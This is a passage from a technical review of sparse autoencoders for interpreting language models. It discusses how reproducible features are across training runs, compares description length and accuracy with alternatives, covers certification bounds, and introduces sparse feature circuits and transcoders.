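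Comparing two runs can't show whether a latent reappears nearly every time or about half the time. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent's direction reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training for longer reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

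Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a smaller version of this experiment, with three seeds on Pythia-70M. The results of the three papers are hard to compare, because each counts a match differently:

| Experiment | Latents | A latent counts if | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | encoder and direction both match the same latent in one other run | 30% |
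| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | encoder and direction both match the same latent in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | its direction reappears in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M | 8,192 | its direction reappears in both other runs | 64% |

The share falls as dictionaries get larger, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding about width, but the models and definitions also differ from row to row.

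The unstable latents, those that fail to return, also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off stable latents in one test and four times as many unstable ones in another, because unstable latents fire less often. Switching off the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable latents.

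### Why some latents return

A latent can fail to reappear when the SAE is retrained, even if it reflects something real in the network. Suppose the network represents a property in a plane that has no preferred directions. Two training runs may find the same plane but describe it with different sets of directions, so their individual latents differ.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of the features unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar subspaces for them.

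In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents lie closer to a shared subspace than the stable ones do. The subspace that best fits one run's unstable latents also fits those of other runs well. But its effective dimension, a measure of how many dimensions the directions fill, is about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable latents. A random subspace of that size would also capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so the agreement between runs is informative mainly when it holds in a subspace with far fewer dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

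Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability measurable in a single run. The best was crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is more crowded 82% of the time, while firing frequency identifies it 61% of the time. They had expected isolated latents to be more stable, because an isolated direction seems easier to find in every run than one of many similar directions.

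A latent in a crowded region may have a match in another run by accident, because there are many candidates. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the matched latents fire. A stable latent's activity typically had a correlation of 0.90 with its match's activity and close to zero with the second-best match's. Crowded latents therefore have real counterparts in other runs. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every SAE represents with many latents. But if the text causes an SAE to split a concept in a particular way, every run on that text may split it the same way, so the boundaries of reproducible latents could still come from the data.

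Stability also almost disappeared when the SAE used too many latents at once. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of latents were stable, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. The activations have only 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active latents is barely sparse. Almost four fifths of that SAE's latents hardly ever fired.

### Changing the training data

More training data continues to change an SAE's dictionary after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data preserved Gemma-2-2B's predictions almost as well as the reference SAEs. But by Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its latents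 with the reference. The share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%.

Even these figures may be too high, because the runs may have started from the same random weights, which makes agreement easier. In two of the three example pairs of matching latents that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same position number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had differed. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually learn the same dictionary as one trained on all of it, but the proof assumes that the training objective has only one best dictionary, which is disputed.

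More fundamentally, the kind of text matters because no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book-length theory of deep learning (2026).

The same network can yield different dictionaries when the training text differs. If two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of length 1, are always active together at strength 1 in a text, using one latent per feature gives a summed strength of 2. A single latent along $f_1 + f_2$ reconstructs the same activation at strength $\sqrt2 \approx 1.4$, so training that penalizes summed strength favors the merged latent. In a second text, where the features also occur apart, the merged latent reconstructs badly, which pushes training toward separate latents.

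Results from real models also suggest, though less directly, that the features depend on the training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The varied samples contained more unusually large activations, and SAEs trained on them usually scored higher on automated interpretation but preserved the model's predictions less well. Cho and colleagues (2025), as cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argued that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to the model and reported that SAEs trained on text generated by the model itself agreed better across seeds. A more direct test would be to train SAEs on two different corpora, such as code and fiction, and compare the feature overlap between corpora with the overlap between seeds on one corpus.

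### SAEs on random networks

A more drastic check keeps the text but removes everything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model and then trained ordinary TopK SAEs on it, whereas the frozen baselines described earlier randomised parts of the SAE.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions. In one, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated.

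For the largest model, the automated interpretation scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar in many settings. The overlap in interpretation scores is common but not universal. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

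The high scores make sense because a random network still gives the word "cat" similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "cat", and another language model can describe that latent correctly. Heap and colleagues suggest that the input may already have a sparse structure that random networks preserve, or that random networks may add sparse structure themselves. They leave open which explanation is right.

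One measure did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers respond to more abstract properties, but stayed low in randomised models because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

Trained and random networks also differ in how reproducible their SAE latents are. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still get high interpretation scores. This is good evidence that SAEs on trained networks pick up something that comes from training, but it doesn't show that each stable latent is a unit the network uses.

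### The argument against fitting activations alone

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) raised the concern that SAEs may learn more about the dataset than about the network's computation. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, 2025) similarly argued that methods fitted only to activations find structure in the data that the network may not use.

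An SAE's loss function has no term for what later layers do with an activation. Suppose an activation has one direction with a variance of 9, which no later layer uses, and another with a variance of 1, which determines the next token. An SAE that reproduces only the first direction explains 90% of the variance but loses all the information that determines the next token.

The problem remains even if the network uses every direction. A linear map in a later layer produces the same result however the activation is written as a sum, so the map gives no reason to prefer one dictionary over another. SAE training selects a dictionary that makes the sums sparse on the training text. Nonlinear steps, such as a ReLU, can make some directions special to the network, but ordinary SAE training doesn't take those steps into account.

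A defender can answer that the network learned from text as well. If a property recurs in the text and helps predict the next token, training favors representing it, so some agreement between structure in the data and structure in the network is likely. But this doesn't settle which of two dictionaries is right when both reconstruct the activations equally well, which the experiments on size and seed show is common. Some researchers have concluded that one should split up the network's weights instead of its activations, an approach called parameter decomposition.

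### Making dictionaries more consistent

Others think that better training can fix much of the disagreement between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency as a goal and report it routinely. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs reached a consistency of 0.80 with settings chosen to give the highest consistency. This figure is an average similarity after one-to-one matching, so it doesn't mean that 80% of latents were shared. Rare latents were much less consistent than common ones, with average similarities of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

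Studies disagree about which SAE architecture gives the most consistent features. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed with each other better than TopK SAEs did. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs more stable. With about 60 active latents, 0.3% of the ReLU SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 10% of the TopK SAE's, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%). Part of the disagreement may come from latents that rarely fire, which lowered the ReLU SAE's average consistency in Song and colleagues' experiment.

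Gerasimov and colleagues gained stability without that loss. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

Consistency across training runs helps with a mathematical description, because other researchers can reproduce the parts and reuse their labels. It helps less with taking features out of superposition. An objective that rewards absorption does so in every run, so dictionaries can be consistent even when their features are wrong.

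A measure with a similar name has the same limitation. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) claims that a variant of the JumpReLU SAE can identify a network's basic units, on the evidence that it scores highly on fidelity (explained variance) and "stability". Stability here means that the directions overlap too little for different sparse combinations to be confused, not that another run would find the same directions. With $K$ active latents, the largest overlap between two directions must be below $1/(2K-1)$. The six-latent dictionary for the triangle uses one latent at a time, so its limit is 1. Its largest overlap, measured by the ordinary inner product, is 0.5, so it meets the condition. It also reconstructs perfectly, yet it splits each feature across three latents.

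### Several valid dictionaries

Another reply is that different dictionaries can all be correct. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Each run had found the features but used its spare latents differently. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't rule out good recovery, at least when the dictionary has more latents than the data has features.

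Some concepts may also have no single correct set of directions. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work that found that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with few or many latents, starting at any point, and no choice is more faithful than the others.

This reply works well for mathematical description. Two descriptions can both be accurate, just as two coordinate systems can both give the same position on a map, and we can choose between them by length. The reply could also work for decompilation if the layers' dictionaries fit together. But accepting it means giving up part of the claim about superposition, that the network has particular features with particular directions. If only the subspace is reproducible, then the SAE has recovered only the subspace.

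### Training on the network's output

Braun and colleagues changed the objective instead. They train their end-to-end SAE to keep the network's predicted probabilities close to the original ones, rather than to reconstruct the activation. During training, they insert the SAE's output into the network and run the remaining layers with their weights fixed. A sparsity penalty still limits the number of active latents. A second version is also trained to keep the later layers' activations close to their original values, so that the network computes its output in a similar way.

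They compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small that did roughly equal damage to its predictions. GPT-2's own prediction loss was 3.139.

| The SAE learns to preserve | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

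The ordinary SAE needed about two or more times as many active latents as the other SAEs for the same or worse predictions. This supports the argument against fitting activations alone, since many of the ordinary SAE's latents describe variation that has little effect on the output. The other SAEs' latents were no harder to interpret, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

This is the strongest reply for mathematical description because it improves accuracy with fewer active latents and a smaller dictionary. The version trained on the output alone is risky for decompilation. It changed the later layers' activations much more than the ordinary SAE did, so the network may have reached the same predictions by a different computation. Its latents also differed considerably between seeds, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same output. The version also trained to preserve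 the later layers' activations largely avoided both problems.

Neither version removes the incentive for absorption, because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction, and so the later layers and the output stay the same. Training on the output can discourage latents that the network ignores, but it can't favor correct latents over absorbed ones.

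## Do they give a short and accurate description of a network?

Disagreement between dictionaries matters less for a mathematical description, which can be good even if its parts aren't the network's own features. But SAEs might still fail to shorten the description, or lose too much of the network's behaviour.

### What should get shorter

In his agenda, Sharkey claimed that the sparsity penalty leads to shorter descriptions because it reduces the number of active latents. In the discussion that followed, Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, objected that an SAE has more latents than the network has neurons, and the network predicts worse with the SAE inserted, so the description has more parts and is less accurate. Fewer parts are active on each input, but judging descriptions by that number would, in the limit, favour a dictionary with one latent for every input, which is perfectly sparse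 and useless. Anyone willing to accept worse predictions could get a shorter description by training a smaller model.

Sharkey replied that one should compress the network together with its dataset. If a network computes in superposition, what it does depends on which features are in the input, so one has to describe its behaviour on data. That description grows in proportion to the dataset if each input has its own latent, but if latents are reusable, a new input adds little to it, because the input is mostly a new combination of parts already described. Sharkey also thought that a smaller network wouldn't help. If it performed as well as the original, it would have to do the same work in more superposition, and the description of its behaviour on the data would be about as long. This last point doesn't quite answer Jenner, whose smaller model only had to match the network with SAEs inserted,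 not the original.

When Jenner summed up the exchange, Sharkey agreed that SAEs give a longer description of the network alone than its neurons do. But he claimed that they give a short description of the network and the data together, by listing the parts active on each input. Jenner answered that this claim depends mostly on what "part", "active" and "compress" mean, and that nobody had defined them.

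"Part" could mean a neuron, a latent, a connection or a line of code. If any program is allowed, the shortest one that reproduces the network probably resembles neither neurons nor latents. "Active" is clear for a latent, which is exactly zero on most tokens, but in many language models a neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, so the number of active neurons depends on a cut-off. "Compress" needs a definition that specifies which regularities can be used to shorten the description, because a plain list of active parts always grows with the dataset. The best measure Jenner could think of was the number of connections in a circuit that approximates the network on the data. SAEs might do well on this measure if each latent depended on only a few latents in the previous layer, but he doubted that they would beat even the original network. Sharkey said he had no formal definition to offer.

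Greenblatt raised a more general doubt, arguing that a full account of a network can hardly be much smaller than the network itself. By his estimate, a 10-terabyte model would need a manual of about 10 terabytes, or ten million books as long as *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might reduce that to 100,000 books. One reason to believe him is that a full account has to include the vast number of separate facts stored in a language model's weights. Sharkey found the estimate reasonable, but he expected AI systems to do most of the reading, and he made a good case that many uses need only a partial account. An audit for deception, for example, might have to explain only 0.0001% of the network.

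### The cost in bits

Sharkey's version of the claim is easy to test for one layer. Take a model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma-2-2B's, and an SAE with 65,536 latents, of which 60 are active on each token. We write every number with 8 bits. Naming the active latents takes

$$\log_2\binom{65{,}536}{60} \approx 690 \text{ bits}$$

and their strengths take $60 \times 8 = 480$ bits, for a total of about 1,170. The raw activation takes $2{,}304 \times 8 = 18{,}432$ bits, almost 16 times as much.

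The reader also needs the decoder to turn the latents back into an activation, and the decoder takes $65{,}536 \times 2{,}304 \times 8$, or about 1.2 billion, bits. The SAE saves about 17,260 bits per token, so the savings match the decoder's length after about 70,000 tokens. Researchers train SAEs on billions of tokens, so the decoder's length hardly matters on Sharkey's terms. But it matters a great deal if the aim is to describe the network alone, because the decoders for such dictionaries at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would contain 3.9 billion numbers, compared with 2.6 billion in the whole model.

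However, this comparison ignores the reconstruction error. The raw activation is accurate to 8 bits, while the SAE's version might explain 85% of the variance. If that accuracy is good enough, we can also write the raw activation much more coarsely. Information theory gives the number of bits that an ideal code needs per dimension to explain a share $v$ of the variance:

$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1}{1-v}$$

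The formula holds for independent numbers that follow a bell curve. These are the hardest to compress for a given variance, so real activations need no more bits than it gives. For $v = 0.85$, that is 1.37 bits per dimension, or about 3,150 bits for the activation. The SAE may still give a shorter description at equal accuracy, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of 16 to less than 3. It must then describe at least 600,000 tokens before it saves as many bits as its decoder takes up.

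### Choosing an SAE by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turned this kind of accounting into a method for choosing between SAEs. They imagine sending activations to a friend, who receives the decoder once and then the active latents for each token. Among SAEs that reconstruct equally well, the best is the one with the shortest message, which they call the minimum-description-length SAE. If $D$ is the number of latents and $B$ the number of bits per strength, a token costs at most about

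$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Describing an activation with a public GPT-2 SAE (25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength) takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the raw activation. The SAE explained 93% of the variance, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it with an exact copy is slightly unfair. The comparison is more unfair than that, because an ideal code for the raw activations would need at most about 1,470 bits to explain 93%, which removes most of the SAE's advantage. The SAE regains a little if the message doesn't have to specify the order of the latents, since its description then takes about 1,100 bits.

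Their third case is Jenner's useless extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them. More importantly, a dictionary needs entries only for the activations that occur. With ten billion tokens of data, naming one entry takes about 33 bits, so such a dictionary needs far fewer bits per token than the SAE. But the dictionary itself is too large. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the length of the dictionary (the decoder) because it doesn't normally depend on the amount of data, but here it grows with every token. A fair count therefore has to include it, even though it is negligible for ordinary SAEs.

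"Interpretability as Compression" tested the method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs with different widths and L0 values but the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and most of the message was spent on how strongly each latent was active. Very wide and sparse SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and identifying the active ones took many bits. The shortest message came from an SAE of intermediate width and sparsity, whose latents were pen strokes that could belong to several digits. This is encouraging because a person would probably also choose strokes, but handwritten digits are far simpler than a language model's activations.

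Description length can also penalize some mergers that sparsity rewards. Suppose properties A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE can use two latents, one for each property, or three latents that never fire together, one each for A alone, B alone and both. The three-latent version always has a lower L0, here 0.19 instead of 0.20. But if we encode each latent separately, it has a longer description, at 0.954 bits per input instead of 0.938. If A and B are still each present on 10% of inputs but occur together on 8%, the merger shortens the description from 0.938 bits to 0.685.

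Hierarchies work in a similar way. Suppose an "animal" latent should fire on 25% of inputs and a "bird" latent on 5%, always alongside "animal". Sparsity favours absorption, where "animal" does not fire when "bird" does. A code that records whether "bird" fires only for inputs where "animal" fires needs 0.992 bits per input, while the absorbed version needs 1.008. Minimising description length therefore slightly favours the hierarchy we would want.

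These preferences depend on the code. The two-latent and three-latent dictionaries carry the same information, so a code that exploited every dependence between latents would need the same number of bits for either. They differ here because Ayonrinde and colleagues encode latents separately, apart from simple trees. They argue that people can't understand a latent if they have to keep track of all the others at once. This is a sensible choice, but it makes their definition of "compress" depend partly on a view about what people can understand.

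In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use a related idea to count parts. They calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the number of effective features as $e^{H}$, where $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ is the entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares count as four, while four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2. In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. It is a less arbitrary count than the size of the dictionary, but a latent with a small share of the activation can still have a large effect on the output, and a description that omits it would be inaccurate.

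### How much performance survives

The most direct test of accuracy is how well the network still predicts text with the SAE inserted. Gao and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 with an SAE inserted predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

Suppose that loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute, and that the original network has a loss of 2.00. A model trained with 10% of the compute would then have a loss of 2.24. To match a model trained with 75% of the compute, the SAE would have to keep the loss below 2.03, so that the increase is about an eighth as large.

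Greenblatt would bet against the claim that mild changes to SAEs will let researchers write short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, a sceptic had already argued that the field was far from ambitious success because its work explained so little of models' performance. Greenblatt put the chance of fully succeeding at ambitious interpretability at about 5% before AI greatly speeds up the research, and perhaps 10% before AI makes humans obsolete.

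The 10% figure supports him but doesn't settle the bet. The test made the loss smaller in one way, because the SAE computed the exact strength of each latent. Predicting those strengths from descriptions would presumably increase the loss further. But the test was also demanding, because Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Everything the earlier layers had computed therefore had to pass through the SAE, whereas replacing a single component, such as one MLP, leaves most of that information intact.

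Dictionaries have improved since then. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with up to a million latents on Google's Gemma 3 models, and fine-tuned a few of them end to end to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. Expressing their accuracy as training compute would require a series of comparable Gemma models trained with different amounts of compute. The more accurate descriptions are also longer. For the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, they trained million-latent dictionaries at four layers, and the directions in four such dictionaries take about 22 billion numbers.

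The network can also be adapted to the SAE. In *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) froze the SAE and fine-tuned the rest of the model around it, which reduced the increase in loss by 30–55%. In the example above, a reduction of that size would raise the compute equivalent from 10% to 19–34%, still far below 75%. The SAE would also then describe a slightly different network from the original.

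### What one SAE leaves out

Gao and colleagues found that some error remains however wide an SAE becomes, so features missing from the dictionary can't be the only cause. Their measurements fitted a power law much better when they added a constant error term. In their formula for GPT-4, this constant is about 18% of the variance with 128 active latents. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that sparse sums of directions can't capture efficiently.

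Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this missing part, which they call dark matter, in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They tried to predict the SAE's error from the original activation with a linear map. If an SAE lacks a feature's direction, its error contains that feature's contribution, and a linear map can recover it. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A linear probe also predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The SAE's tendency to underestimate feature strengths doesn't explain why the map could predict the error. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

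The linear map can't predict the rest of the error, and this nonlinear part is harder to remove. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew at a fixed L0. In other layers it fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues also found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. When they trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were less interpretable. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

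A nonlinear error doesn't prove that the network has nonlinear features. An SAE is a nonlinear function, so its error can be nonlinear even when the activation is an exact sparse sum. In the triangle example, the SAE with the three correct directions returns all of the activation when one feature is active but only half of it when two are. Engels and colleagues tested part of this explanation by replacing the encoder with a stronger search for the best latents. Total error fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Weak encoders are therefore probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error, though the dictionaries could still contain the wrong directions.

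Adding the linear part of the error to a description would take few bits. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small set of directions that may be active on every token, to capture subspaces that the sparse latents miss. Twenty such directions at 8 bits each would add 160 bits to the 1,170 in the worked example. Nobody knows how to supply the nonlinear part in so few bits. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the network predicted at most about 10% of the total error.

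### Certifying the network through the SAE

In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, proposed a formal criterion for whether an SAE preserves enough of a network's predictive behaviour. They first run the SAE on calibration text and collect a pool of all latents that were ever active. Then they bound the original network's expected loss using the network with the SAE inserted:

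$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original network's expected loss, and $R(h)$ is the loss with the SAE inserted and restricted to the pool. The term $\epsilon$ is the average gap between the original loss and the loss with the full SAE, $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a latent outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible gap in loss. The certificate adds a margin because these quantities are measured on a finite sample. It counts as informative if it is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability. A stricter version must hold for every pool of the same size.

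GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B each passed with an SAE at one layer, even under the stricter version. The choice of layer made a large difference on Llama-3-8B. The last column below gives the value the certificate would approach with unlimited test data. The original network's loss was 5.29 bits, and guessing gives 16.97 bits.

| Layer | Loss with the SAE inserted | Same top prediction as the original | Limit of the certificate |
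|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that the SAEs at layers 4 to 16 can never give an informative certificate. For layer 16, this conclusion depends on the calibration text. Without the term for missing latents, the limit there would be 16.17, which is below the value for guessing. More calibration text might shrink that term, since at layer 30 it reduced the share of test texts with missing latents from 25% to 0.3%. The SAEs at early layers failed partly because their reconstructions were worse and partly because later layers amplified the errors. On GPT-2 small, the layer mattered much less.

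Passing the test is weak evidence of accuracy. Because $\epsilon$ is close to the increase in loss, the bound is roughly twice the loss with the SAE, minus the original loss. An SAE on Llama-3-8B can therefore pass with a loss of up to about 11 bits, more than twice the original. The layer 30 result is more useful as a plain measurement, since a single replacement near the end of the network changed its top prediction on a third of tokens. Some of the damage may come from the test, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest latents per token in the main runs, whether or not the SAE was trained to work that way.

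The framework also reveals little about the length of a description. The stricter certificate counts about 3,700 bits for specifying which latents are in the pool at layer 30, but it leaves out their directions, which would take more than four billion bits at 8 bits per number. That pool contained 130,700 of the 131,072 latents, so a description of the layer would have to include almost all of them.

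### Accuracy against total length

Length and accuracy are each easy to improve alone, so a test of SAEs for this purpose should plot accuracy against total description length, for both SAEs and the alternatives. The total length is the length of everything written once, plus the length per token times the number of tokens. The SAE here is the one from the worked example.

| Parts | Written once | Written for each token |
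|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 151 million numbers for the directions | Names and strengths of about 60 latents |
| Neurons | Nothing beyond the network's weights | A value for every neuron that isn't close to zero |
| Principal components | 5.3 million numbers for the directions | A value for each component kept |
| A smaller model | All of its weights | Its own activations |

Accuracy should be judged by how closely the predictions agree with the original network's, as well as by the loss. A smaller model can match the loss of a network with an SAE inserted but make different mistakes, in which case it doesn't describe the original network. The smaller model is still a demanding comparison for the SAE. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted reaches the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Under the common rule that model size should grow with the square root of training compute,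 that model would have about 32% of GPT-4's weights, whereas the version with the SAE needs all of GPT-4's weights and a dictionary of 16 million latents.

Principal components may be the SAE's closest competitor at a single layer. In the worked example, their directions take about 42 million bits, compared with 1.2 billion for the SAE's, and at 85% explained variance an ideal code for them needs at most 3,150 bits per token. If it needed that many, the SAE would give a shorter total description for any dataset of more than about 590,000 tokens. But the variance in real activations is unevenly spread over the components, which reduces the number of bits needed. If 1,170 bits per token were enough, principal components would give the shorter description for a dataset of any size. Researchers could measure how many bits are needed using public models and SAEs.

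## Can a network be rebuilt so that it runs on these features?

An SAE describes a network's state at one layer but doesn't compute the next state, which decompilation also requires. In Sharkey's agenda, *Sparsify*, the transcoders between layers would learn "interaction features", each of which detects a combination of latents in one layer and switches on a combination in the next. Researchers could then read the influence of one latent on another from the weights, without running intervention experiments. In the discussion under *Sparsify*, Sharkey added that a decompiled network is supposed to approximate the original's behaviour.

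A decompiled network therefore succeeds if it meets three conditions:

- It runs by itself, so nothing that the original network computes enters its forward pass.
- It behaves like the original, both on unfamiliar inputs and when someone changes its internal state partway through.
- Its weights show which latents drive which.

SAEs can't meet these conditions alone, even with a perfect dictionary at every layer, because the original neurons still perform the computation between one dictionary and the next. Suppose one of those neurons computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two latents. If both are 1, the neuron outputs 0.5, and increasing $a$ slightly increases the output by the same amount as $a$. If $b$ is 0 instead, a small change in $a$ has no effect. The effect of $a$ on the next layer therefore depends on $b$, and someone who has both dictionaries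 still needs the original neurons to calculate it.

### Connecting the latents of SAEs

One can still measure these influences on particular inputs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. They wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term:

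$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

This equation is exact because $\epsilon$ is defined as whatever the SAE did not reconstruct. That was 1–15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues treated the latents and these error terms as nodes in a graph of the network's computation. Each error node represents a whole vector that nobody has interpreted.

To find the nodes that matter for grammar, they compared phrases such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". A node's effect is the change in this preference when the node takes the value it has on the other phrase. Measuring every node one by one would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. The nodes with the largest estimated effects form a circuit.

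They then tested the circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value. If $m(C)$ is the preference with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ the preference of the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ the preference with every node at its average, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Marks and colleagues report that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it takes about 1,500 neurons. They warn that the comparison is unfair because one error node can carry far more information than one neuron. The circuit they labelled and explained scored much lower. It has 86 nodes and handles sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with the distant "athlete". Its faithfulness is 0.21, so it reproduces about a fifth of the model's preference for the right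 verb. The more favourable result may be an average over four sentence types, including this one.

The labelled circuit suggests a sensible algorithm. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the clause that interrupts the sentence, and others promote the matching verb form. But when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed, and no circuit could restore it to its normal level. Removing the error nodes for MLPs and attention did less damage. *RelP* (2025) repeated the grammar experiment with a better method for estimating effects, which made the circuits without MLP and attention error nodes more faithful. Better estimates help researchers find the important latents, but the original network still computes each layer from the one before.

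### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces that computation for one MLP. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give its equations as

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the MLP's input, $z$ holds the sparse latents, $f$ is an activation function such as ReLU, and $\tilde{h}'$ is the predicted MLP output. The form is the same as an SAE's. A latent's encoder direction determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the output. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues introduced transcoders for this purpose in 2024.

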